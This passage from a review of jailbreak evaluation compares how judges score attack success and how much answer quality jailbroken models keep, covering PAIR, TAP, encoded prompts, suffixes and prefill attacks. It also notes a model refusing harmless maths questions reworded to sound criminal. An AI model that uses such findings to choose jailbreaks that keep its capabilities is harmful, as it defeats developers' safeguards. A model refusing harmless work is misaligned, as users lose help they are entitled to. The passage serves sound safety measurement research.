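*A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judges are on average only slightly better than chance, a much bleaker conclusion than Mu's. HarmBench's accuracy was 88.3% on Mu's set with refusals, but as low as 45% on some replies from Llama-3.1-8B in *Coin Flip*. The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. *Coin Flip* kept only replies that one judge had already flagged, then balanced harmful and harmless ones, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Judges' verdicts may therefore be least reliable on the replies that produce a high success rate, though the result doesn't mean that half of all verdicts are wrong.

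Newer judges still give conflicting results. In *MultiBreak* (2026), success rates from Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differed by about 30% on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that most of the automatic methods it compared overestimated success, often because jailbroken replies contained a lot of irrelevant material.

Successes that a judge misses matter most when a report turns the success rate into a pass or fail. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a judge missed a third of real successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and would not count as universal.

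Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80% when they all make the same errors. Zhou and colleagues combined HarmBench, GPT-4 and a model that looks for contradictions within a reply, which at least use different kinds of evidence. But agreement between judges can't replace human labels, because judges can agree and be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they sometimes did so almost unanimously. On replies that all the other judges had misjudged, three of the four judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

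### Checking the judge against people

People should label a random sample of replies from the evaluator's own experiment, including some that the judge did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies as successes. If it is wrong about 2% of the other 900, it has missed 18 successes, and checking only the flagged replies would find none of them. The sample also needs to cover each model and each attack, because a judge's accuracy can vary greatly between them.

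Human labellers also need a clear definition of a harmful reply. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Their labels therefore show whether the model refused, but not whether its answer was accurate.

Xie and colleagues read through their fine-tuned judge's errors and found that it tended to accept detailed lists that did not do what the user asked, and to reject real answers that ended with a disclaimer. In the cooking example, it might accept a numbered history of the cake and reject a full recipe that ends with a warning about sugar.

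### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack, separately from how safe it was before. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and sent each request to eight open-weight models, both as written and altered by known jailbreaks. They report results for 11 jailbreaks, each of which uses a single message.

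A reply that contains a refusal can still be judged unsafe. An automated judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe. If the cooking assistant disapproved of sharing its recipe but gave every quantity and step, it would score 0 for approval and 2 for help, so the reply would count as a failure to withhold the recipe.

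The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe replies to plain requests (%) − safe replies under attack (%)

This equals the attack success rate minus the baseline rate of unsafe replies. The table gives the overall result and four of the categories.

| Category | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
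| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Success rates under attack were similar across categories, so attacks made the biggest difference where models had been safest without them. Some of the baselines come from small samples, however. The 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe replies out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

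The gap was 7.57 points overall, but it also varied widely between models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these three models recognised the jailbreaks and refused, whether they failed to understand the altered requests, or whether the judge misread their replies.

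The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On 859 human-labelled replies to jailbreaks, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of any model's replies as unsafe. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than typical ones, so the error rate in the main results is unknown. Comparing plain and altered requests removes the effect of these errors only if the judge is equally accurate on both. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies to plain requests and 12% of safe replies to jailbreaks, a model that was always safe would appear 7 points less safe on jailbreaks.

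The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but less well on approval (0.54) and practical help (0.63). One person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of human labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

### What makes two success rates comparable

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. The drop to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. To let readers make a fair comparison, a report should state:

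- which requests it used, how the researchers chose them, and how often the unmodified model answered them
- the exact model version, system prompt, message format and temperature
- the maximum length of each reply, and how much of it the judge read
- the number of attempts per request, and whether one success was enough
- what counted as success, and which judge, prompt and threshold the researchers used
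- how many replies people checked, how they selected them, and how many false successes and missed answers they found for each model and attack

Even when all of these match, a small difference may be due to chance. If one jailbreak succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and another succeeds on 38 of a different 100, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the results don't show which is more effective. Testing both on the same requests usually narrows the margin, because some requests are harder than others for any jailbreak.

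## Measuring the quality lost under a jailbreak

Even an accurate success rate can be a poor measure of how good the answers are. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that consisted only of translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the start of one alarming reply. When Souly and colleagues generated the full replies, they were vague or incoherent and contained no useful information.

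### Scoring how useful a reply looks

The researchers built StrongREJECT to give such replies low scores. Its judge model rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Suppose the cooking assistant gives its withheld recipe but leaves out most of the quantities, and the judge rates the reply 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. The ratings become 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is 0.5.

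The formula has no term for accuracy, so a recipe that gives exact quantities but leaves out the flour could score 1. Souly and colleagues started with ten qualities, including usefulness and relevance, and kept the two that best predicted their own scores for replies to 15 prompts. That is a small sample on which to base a formula, but the formula's scores agreed well with other people's ratings. On 1,361 labelled replies, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.01 above the labellers' average, while the average from matching refusal phrases was 0.48 above it. The labellers rated how fully jailbroken each reply was, which is easier to judge than whether its facts were right.

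The result also depends on the judge model. *JailMeter* (2026) found that most evaluation methods improved with a more capable judge, but StrongREJECT's precision and recall fell to zero with GPT-5.1. The paper attributes this to a strict criterion that a stronger model applies too rigidly.

### Early evidence of lost ability

Souly and colleagues used StrongREJECT to score 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests. Only six averaged more than 0.3 on GPT-4o. These averages mix refusals with poor answers, so the researchers ran two further experiments in which refusal should have had little effect.

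Researchers first applied the jailbreaks to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral 8×7B that its developers had trained to answer harmful requests. Because Dolphin answers these requests without a jailbreak, a drop in its score should reflect worse answers. The researchers then applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often stopped safety-trained models from refusing tended to produce lower scores.

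The MMLU result is more informative about accuracy because its questions have known answers. But with 171 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. GPT-4o may also have refused some harmless questions because the text around them looked like a jailbreak, which would lower its score even if its ability were unchanged. Souly and colleagues assumed this did not happen.

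### Making harmless questions forbidden

Measuring the loss on harmful requests is difficult because judging the answers takes expert knowledge, and a poor answer may be the best the model could have given even without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original versions, which had not been made to refuse.

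The biology questions were 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biosecurity. The mathematics questions were 1,000 primary-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, which sorts them into five levels of difficulty.

The simplest way to induce refusal was a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions on the topic. The jailbreaks could not change that instruction. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 questions paired with refusals in varied wording. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of questions with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 69.5% with the system prompt, so it would have answered about three questions in ten without any jailbreak, presumably at close to its normal accuracy. Those answers could make a jailbreak look less harmful to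 accuracy than it was.

The third way used safety training that the model's developer had already given it. Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o reword GSM8K problems to involve crime or weapons while keeping the numbers and arithmetic, and named the result EvilMath. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these questions, even though a correct answer was only a number.

Rewording a problem can make it harder or leave out something needed to solve it. As a control, the researchers created UnicornMath, which replaced the harmful words with fanciful ones such as unicorns, magic potions and rare gemstones. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model correctly answered the fanciful version. They also used accuracy on UnicornMath as the baseline, so that they would not mistake the effect of unfamiliar subject matter for damage from the jailbreak.

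This control was necessary because Llama 3.1 405B's baseline accuracy was 95.1% on GSM8K but only 52.0% on UnicornMath. If an evaluator had used GSM8K as the baseline for reworded questions, a jailbreak that did no damage could have appeared to reduce the model's accuracy by 45%.

The paper is less clear about how the filter affected the baseline. It lists Claude's accuracy on UnicornMath as 56.5%, although Claude had correctly answered the fanciful version of every question that passed the filter. If the baseline includes questions that failed the filter, the measured loss is too small. Using only the answers that passed would overstate the loss, because some would have been lucky and Claude might not repeat them. Measuring the baseline by asking Claude the surviving questions again would avoid both errors.

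### Success rate, accuracy and tax

Nikolić and colleagues measure how often the model answers separately from how often its answers are right:

success rate = P(the model answers)

accuracy given success = P(the answer is correct | the model answers)

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy given success) / baseline accuracy

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second formula leaves out every question the model refused. Baseline accuracy is the original model's accuracy on all the questions, with no induced refusal and no jailbreak.

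Suppose the cooking assistant normally answers questions about scaling recipes, such as how many eggs four cakes need if one cake needs three, and gets 90% right. An operator then tells it to refuse these questions. An evaluator tries two jailbreaks on 100 questions each.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 80 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 60 | 18 |
| Accuracy given success | 75% | 90% |
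| Jailbreak tax | 16.7% | 0% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 60% | 18% |

For jailbreak A, accuracy given success is 60/80, or 75%, and the tax is (90 − 75)/90, or 16.7%. Its overall yield, the share of all questions that get a correct answer, is 60%. Jailbreak B has no tax because its few answers are as accurate as usual, but its yield is only 18%. The tax measures how badly a jailbreak damages answers, while the yield measures how much correct information a user could get.

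With 80 answers, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points, so the tax for jailbreak A could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. Using 1,000 questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did in their main tests, would narrow this range.

Their description of success is inconsistent. One passage counts a reply to a mathematics question as a success only if the number is correct, while the formula counts any answer. The formula must be what they intended, because if every success were correct by definition, no jailbreak could have a positive tax. They also required answers in a fixed format, so a reply that begins to solve the problem but never reaches an answer should lower the success rate and leave the tax unchanged.

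Jailbreak taxes on multiple-choice and open questions are not directly comparable. Llama 3.1 70B's baseline accuracy on the biology questions was 79.2%, and guessing among four options would score about 25%. A jailbreak that reduced the model to guessing would therefore have a tax of only 68%. On mathematics, where guessing rarely works, the same damage would produce a tax close to 100%.

### What each type of attack cost

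The main results are for Llama 3.1 70B with the system prompt that forbade the topic. They varied enormously between attacks.

| Type of attack | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| An added instruction that permits the topic | No loss in biology or mathematics |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers | Little loss in either |
| Many examples of answered questions in the prompt | Little loss in either |
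| An optimised suffix added to the question | Much less loss than TAP on GSM8K |
| Translation into another language | More than 40% lost on the hardest mathematics |
| TAP, in which another model rewrites the prompt | More than 40% lost on the hardest mathematics, and more on GSM8K |
| PAIR, an earlier rewriting method | 91% lost on GSM8K and more than 80% on the hardest mathematics |

A loss of 91% from PAIR means that the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.9% to about 8% on the questions it answered. The largest fall anywhere in the study was 92%, also in mathematics. (An earlier workshop abstract for *The Jailbreak Tax* put it at 97%.)

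The optimised suffixes come from a search that rewards replies that open by agreeing. On GSM8K they succeeded about as often as TAP, but the two attacks had very different taxes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported almost no loss from an optimised suffix on Claude models. The tax excludes replies that never reach an answer, so an attack can have a low tax even if it often fails to produce one. This result can therefore be consistent with the earlier finding that target-loss attacks mostly produced refusals or incomplete and unfaithful replies.

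The pattern suggests that most of the loss in quality comes from rewriting the prompt. An added instruction, a set of examples and a suffix all leave the question's wording unchanged, whereas PAIR and TAP put the question into a new context and translation replaces every word. If overriding refusal were the main cause of the loss, the attacks at the top of the table should also have caused large losses.

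Rewriting can also change the problem. If the question about eggs becomes a story about a busy baker and the number of cakes disappears, the assistant can't give the right answer however well it reasons. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues tested a version of PAIR that told the rewriting model to change only the context, and they gave TAP a similar instruction. The instruction does not guarantee that the question stays intact, so a person would still need to compare a sample of the rewritten questions with the originals.

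An evaluator could separate these causes by giving the altered prompts to the original model, which has no induced refusal to overcome. Suppose the original model gets 90% of the recipe questions right in English and 70% in Swahili, and the jailbroken assistant gets 68% right in Swahili. Nearly all of the loss would come from the language. Souly and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tested jailbreak prompts on Dolphin, a model that was already willing to answer.

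Some of the errors were mistakes in reasoning. In one example, the model correctly compared two workers' earnings in the fanciful version of a problem and got a difference of 20 kilograms. In the harmful version, under a jailbreak that added many examples, it split the shipments between pay rates for no reason and got 7. One such error doesn't show that the jailbreak lowered accuracy, because the original model also makes mistakes.

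### What did and did not predict the tax

An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its jailbreak tax. When the system prompt forbade mathematics, most attacks succeeded on fewer than half of the GSM8K questions, and attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Adding many examples to the prompt preserved accuracy in biology but succeeded less than 20% of the time. When models were fine-tuned to refuse, success and tax were still only weakly correlated. Only Llama 3.1 405B, on the biology questions, showed a slight tendency for the most successful attacks to have the highest taxes.

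Model size did not reliably predict the jailbreak tax either. Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, found similarly high taxes for most attacks, and concluded that greater capability does not reduce the loss. Their evidence is limited because all three models came from one family and the 70B and 405B models had almost the same baseline on GSM8K (93.9% and 95.1%). *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* concluded that greater capability does reduce the loss in Claude models.

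Harder problems did not bring higher taxes. The researchers tested GSM8K and levels 1, 3 and 5 of MATH, and the losses from PAIR and TAP were greatest on GSM8K, the easiest of the four. One possible reason is that rewriting spoils questions regardless of how hard they are. If it makes a share g of the questions unanswerable and has no other effect, then

accuracy given success = (1 − g) × baseline accuracy

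and the tax equals g at every level of difficulty. If jailbreaks mainly caused extra errors in reasoning, the tax should rise on problems that need more steps. The flat result fits spoiled questions better, though it can't rule out a mixture of the two.

The same tax can also mean very different absolute losses. Llama 3.1 70B's baseline was 44.5% on level 5 of MATH, so an 80% tax would remove about 36 percentage points. On GSM8K, the same tax would remove about 75.

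### Whether induced refusal resembles safety training

A system prompt that forbids mathematics crudely imitates safety training. It states one rule about one topic, while real safety training covers many kinds of harm and often combines several methods, so the jailbreaks might interact with it differently. The induced refusal might also have damaged the models before the jailbreaks.

Nikolić and colleagues have good evidence that inducing refusal did not damage the models. The added instruction restored full accuracy, so the system prompt had not reduced the model's underlying ability. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on subjects it had not been made to refuse. When they made it refuse mathematics, its accuracy on humanities and social science questions went from 83.6% to 84.6% with fine-tuning and to 84.1% with a system prompt. When they made it refuse biology, its accuracy on the easiest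 MATH problems went from 88.5% to 87.0% with fine-tuning and to 91.2% with a system prompt.

The evidence on the forbidden subject is less direct for the fine-tuned models. Retraining them on ordinary questions and answers undid the refusals and preserved most of their accuracy. But the retraining could also have taught them something about the subject, or just the expected answer format, which would have hidden a small loss of accuracy from the earlier fine-tuning.

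The researchers answer the broader objection with EvilMath, which relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the questions, and the largest fall in accuracy was 26%. Accuracy can therefore also fall when a jailbreak bypasses a developer's own safety training. The fall was much smaller than the 91% on Llama, but the model, the questions and the baseline all differed. The result is much stronger evidence that jailbreaks can reduce accuracy than of how much they reduce it.

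EvilMath is an unusual test of safety training because its questions sound harmful but the answers would not help anyone do harm. Refusing the questions is therefore closer to over-refusal. A model might respond differently to a jailbreak when the task is actually dangerous.

### Harmless questions in place of harmful ones

Even if the refusal is realistic, a number or a multiple-choice letter is much shorter than the instructions a user might seek with a harmful request. Small errors compound, so the tax on a whole procedure can be much higher than on one step. If a jailbreak lowers the cooking assistant's accuracy on each step of a recipe from 98% to 95%, the tax is 3% for one step but 27% for a ten-step recipe, assuming independent errors.

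The opposite problem arises when a harmful reply does not need to be accurate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that help with a harmful activity may require correct, usable information, whereas the text of a harassing message may be harmful in itself. A large drop in a model's mathematics score would therefore not show that it had become less able to write an insulting message.

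*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer to a harmful request as a success only if it is relevant, agrees with reliable evidence, puts any dependent steps in a workable order, and is complete enough to use. By this standard, a confidently written cake recipe would fail if it left out the flour or put baking before mixing. The paper presents the check as an addition to tests of refusal and policy compliance, since some replies break a developer's rules even when they are wrong. The check can show that an answer is bad, but an evaluator would still need to compare it with the original model's answer to find out how much the jailbreak worsened it.

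Nikolić and colleagues chose harmless questions because they could verify the answers and measure a baseline. They suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of leading models without safety training. Researchers could then measure the loss in quality directly on harmful tasks, provided the results can be checked, as in cybersecurity.

### When the answered questions are easier

The researchers calculate accuracy only on answered questions so that the tax doesn't depend on how often a jailbreak works. The drawback is that the baseline covers all questions, and the answered ones may differ from the rest.

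In the cooking example, suppose 50 of the 100 questions are easy and 50 are hard. The original assistant answers all the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones correctly, so its baseline accuracy is 90%. A jailbreak that does no damage gets answers to all 50 easy questions but only 10 hard ones. All 50 easy answers and 8 of the 10 hard answers are correct. Accuracy given success is then 58/60, or 96.7%, and the tax is −7.4%, so the jailbreak appears to have improved the assistant.

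An evaluator can fix this by comparing the original and jailbroken models on the same questions. If the original model also gets 58 of those 60 right, the jailbreak tax is zero. The comparison needs no extra replies because the original model has already answered every question for the baseline.

Even when a report gives only totals, a reader can work out how much selection might matter. With jailbreak A, the assistant answered 80 questions and got 60 right. The original got 90 of all 100 right, so it got between 70 and 80 of those 80 right. A matched tax would therefore be between 14% (1 − 60/70) and 25% (1 − 60/80). The reported 16.7% is near the bottom of that range. For PAIR and TAP on EvilMath, the range would be very narrow because the model answered more than 99% of the questions.

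Later results show that negative taxes occur in practice. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) repeated the mathematics test on Llama 3.1 70B and found several negative taxes on competition problems. It attributed them to selection, but selection can't fully explain them. On level 1 of MATH, one jailbroken version answered 79% of all the questions correctly, compared with 70% for the original model. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, so leaving out hard ones could not have raised that share.

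A low baseline may partly explain the negative tax. Nikolić and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on level 1 at 90.1%, 20 percentage points higher than the baseline used here. With their figure as the baseline, the same jailbroken answers would have a tax of about 10% instead of −16%. This shows that an unusually low baseline can hide a loss, but it is not a proper correction, because the two studies may have used different questions and limits on reply length.

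### Harmful tasks with harmless counterparts

Another way to measure retained ability is to pair each harmful task with a similar harmless one. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It contains 110 malicious tasks and a harmless version of each on the same topic. Each task needs two to eight simulated tools, and most of the scoring uses fixed checks. For a harmless cooking task, these might test whether the agent looked up the recipe before ordering the ingredients and ordered the right amounts. A language model judges only what fixed checks can't, such as whether a message is convincing.

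The researchers applied one jailbreak to every model. The next table shows each model's scores on the malicious tasks it did not refuse and on the harmless versions. The last column shows the result of the tax formula for those scores.

| Model | Refusals, before → after jailbreak | Score on malicious tasks under jailbreak | Score on harmless versions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% → 16.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 0.1% |
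| GPT-4o | 48.9% → 13.6% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 6.3% |

Claude lost almost no quality under the jailbreak, and GPT-4o lost fairly little. Some of GPT-4o's loss may not reflect lower ability, because Andriushchenko and colleagues saw it begin some tasks and then write a respectful message instead of an abusive one. This would fail the checks even though the model was able to write either message.

This fits the 2025 results better than it first appears to, because the jailbreak in *AgentHarm* added text to the request without rewriting it, as did the attacks on Llama that caused little loss of performance. Nikolić and colleagues note that *AgentHarm* tested only one jailbreak for lost ability and relied on a language model for the subjective parts of the scoring. An evaluator can't assume that a jailbreak which rewrites or translates the task would preserve performance equally well.

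The scores may also miss some loss of ability, because Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the tasks mainly to test refusal and describe them as relatively easy. If a model is more capable than the tasks require, a jailbreak could weaken it without lowering its score. The harmless versions may also differ slightly in difficulty from the harmful ones. The comparison leaves out refused tasks, so it could have the same selection effect as the jailbreak tax.

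*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) used a closer comparison for a different jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model did harmless chemistry tasks under two nearly identical prompts, one with the jailbreak's framing and one without it. It performed slightly better with the jailbreak, but a test of only 20 tasks could easily have missed a small drop in performance.

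## Measuring the loss on more capable models

The jailbreak tax, the fraction of normal accuracy that a model loses under a jailbreak, exceeded 90% in the worst case Nikolić and colleagues measured. Most of their results came from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family. A more capable model might lose less, because it is better at understanding convoluted prompts. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu and colleagues tested this on five models from their own company, Anthropic.

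### The jailbreaks, the questions and ten ways of asking

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks. Most came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, either through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, or as testers at the British and American government AI safety institutes. The rest came from published research. Each jailbreak is a fixed template, and many also use a code to disguise the text. None uses another model to reword the question, so the set leaves out PAIR and TAP, which were among the jailbreaks that most reduced Llama's performance.

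The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks:

- WMDP Bio is the biosecurity test that Nikolić and colleagues also used.
- ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures.
- The text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cover practical virology.
- CloningScenarios sets long problems about assembling DNA.
- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

The researchers put each question to each model in ten different ways. They might ask for the answer outright, for example, or tell the model to reason first, to eliminate wrong options, or to decode the prompt before doing anything else. They then kept the best result:

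relative loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak / best accuracy without it)

Taking the best result across different ways of asking guards against understating how much capability an attacker keeps. Suppose the cooking assistant normally answers 90% of questions about scaling recipes correctly. Under a jailbreak, it answers 50% correctly when asked outright and 75% when told to decode the prompt first. An evaluator who only asked outright would report a 44% relative loss in accuracy, but a persistent user would soon find the better way of asking and lose only 17%.

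No single way of asking worked best more than about 20% of the time, and the best one varied by model. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, most often did best when asked directly, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, most often did best when told to decode first. A test that only asked directly would probably have overstated the loss most for Opus 4.6.

The best of ten scores is partly luck, but the baseline is also a best of ten, so much of the luck should cancel out. A real attacker has no answer key for a dangerous question, so they can't tell which of ten replies is right, though they could find a good way of asking by practising on harmless questions. The accuracy the study measured under a jailbreak is therefore closer to the most an attacker could keep than to what a typical attacker would keep.

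Unlike the jailbreak tax, the formula covers every question in the benchmark, so any refusal counts as lost ability.

### A smaller loss in stronger models

The next table gives averages across the five benchmarks and all the jailbreaks. The figures in the middle four rows are averages of the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under jailbreak | Absolute fall (points) | Relative loss |
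|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The absolute fall is the number of correct answers lost per 100 questions. Haiku went from 61.2 to 40.8, a fall of 20.4 percentage points. Relative loss divides the fall by the normal accuracy, so Haiku lost about a third of what it could do. (The paper works out the relative loss on each benchmark and then averages the five, which is why Opus 4.6 at maximum effort has 7.7% and not 7.1/83.6, or 8.5%.)

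Neither number measures how capable the jailbroken model is, which matters most for risk. At maximum effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. The jailbroken model averaged 76.5%, only about a point below Opus 4.5 with no jailbreak.

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss at maximum effort came from CloningScenarios, where its relative loss was 24.5%, compared with an average of about 3.5% on the other four benchmarks. Extra thinking had raised its normal accuracy on CloningScenarios from 75.8% to 97.0% and its accuracy under jailbreaks from 62.7% to 73.2%. Because normal accuracy rose proportionally more, the relative loss increased from 17% to 25%, even though the jailbroken model answered more questions correctly. An evaluator who tracked only the relative loss would have wrongly concluded that extra thinking made the jailbroken model less useful to attackers.

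The benchmark is also small. All the normal scores fit a set of 33 questions, so a single answer is worth 3 percentage points.

### Attacks that encode the question

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the question, for instance by swapping each letter for a symbol, so the model has to decode it before answering. The other nine use role-play, injected instructions or added strings of text. The encoded attacks caused large losses in weaker models, and these losses shrank gradually as models improved. Losses from the other nine dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed in single digits after that.

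Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. In transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the task (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku could not. If the cooking assistant can't decode how many cakes the user wants, it can't work out how many eggs to use, even if it can multiply. A few codes remained difficult for every model.

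One of the nine other attacks adds an optimised suffix, which barely reduced answer quality at any capability level, including Haiku's. As on Llama, the damage seems to come mostly from changing the question's wording, so suppressing refusal need not make the answers worse if the question is left intact.

Zhu and colleagues showed that the extra text in a jailbreak does not distract the model, but not that overcoming a refusal adds little further loss. The benchmark questions are harmless, so the models would presumably have answered most of them anyway, and the loss from each jailbreak was measured whether or not it could defeat a refusal. The evidence about overcoming refusals still comes from the 2025 experiments on Llama, where the model had instructions to refuse. The strongest automated attack in the 2026 study also caused little loss, about 2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

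### Reasoning and prompt length

Averaged over the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues think the difference comes from how much reasoning the questions need. They measured this with the reasoning gap, which is the difference between a model's normal accuracy when asked outright and its best accuracy from the ten ways of asking. The table below compares this gap with the loss. Apart from the two averages above, the losses are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

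| Benchmark | Reasoning gap (points) | Average relative loss | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1.1 | 12.0% | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 11.6% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| VCT | 7.5 | 19.3% | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 24.6% | 31.1% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 21.8% | 39.5% | 5.5% |

On average, scores fell most on the benchmarks that need the most reasoning, but the ordering is not exact. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the gap and the loss. With five benchmarks, a random ordering would match at least that well in 5 of 120 cases. The three models were also tested on the same benchmarks under the same jailbreaks, so their results are hardly independent confirmations. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

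Haiku showed little sign of larger losses on harder questions, losing 30% to 40% on everything. This would be expected if it often couldn't recover the question, because it would then fail on easy and hard questions alike. The same reasoning may explain a conflict with the results on Llama, where harder mathematics did not lead to a larger loss. PAIR and TAP can change a question so much that no model can recover it, whereas an encoded question is still recoverable, but a model that decodes it then has to reason with a long and confusing prompt in its context.

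The researchers suggest that handling the jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They did not test this, but earlier work they cite gives it some support. In that work, models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately.

The number of tokens a jailbreak adds to the prompt was a better predictor of relative loss, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. The correlation reached 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and was weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens on CloningScenarios, so the differences between jailbreaks perhaps mattered less there. The correlation also held among the encoded attacks (0.59) and among the others (0.72), so it is not explained only by encoded prompts being longer.

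Perplexity, a measure of how strange the text looked, did not correlate significantly with the loss. Length itself still may not be the cause, since a longer jailbreak usually has more instructions to follow or more symbols to decode. Padding the ordinary questions with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of this extra work.

A jailbreak can also disrupt the model's reasoning without changing the question. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* measured accuracy under prefill attacks, in which someone other than the model writes the start of its reply. On gpt-oss-120b, almost every attack that skipped the reasoning stage lowered the MATH-500 score by 10 to 54 percentage points, from a normal 96.2%. These attacks lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 14.8 points on average. An opening that kept the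 reasoning stage lowered the scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. Two Qwen3-Next models, which kept reasoning, lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 with most openings.

Skipping the reasoning stage would probably make a model worse at mathematics even without a jailbreak, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of the supplied opening. This makes it useful for evaluators to check that a jailbroken model still reasons before it answers. The paper also notes that many harmful requests depend more on factual knowledge than on reasoning, so the help an attacker gets may fall less than performance in mathematics does.

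### A larger loss on longer tasks

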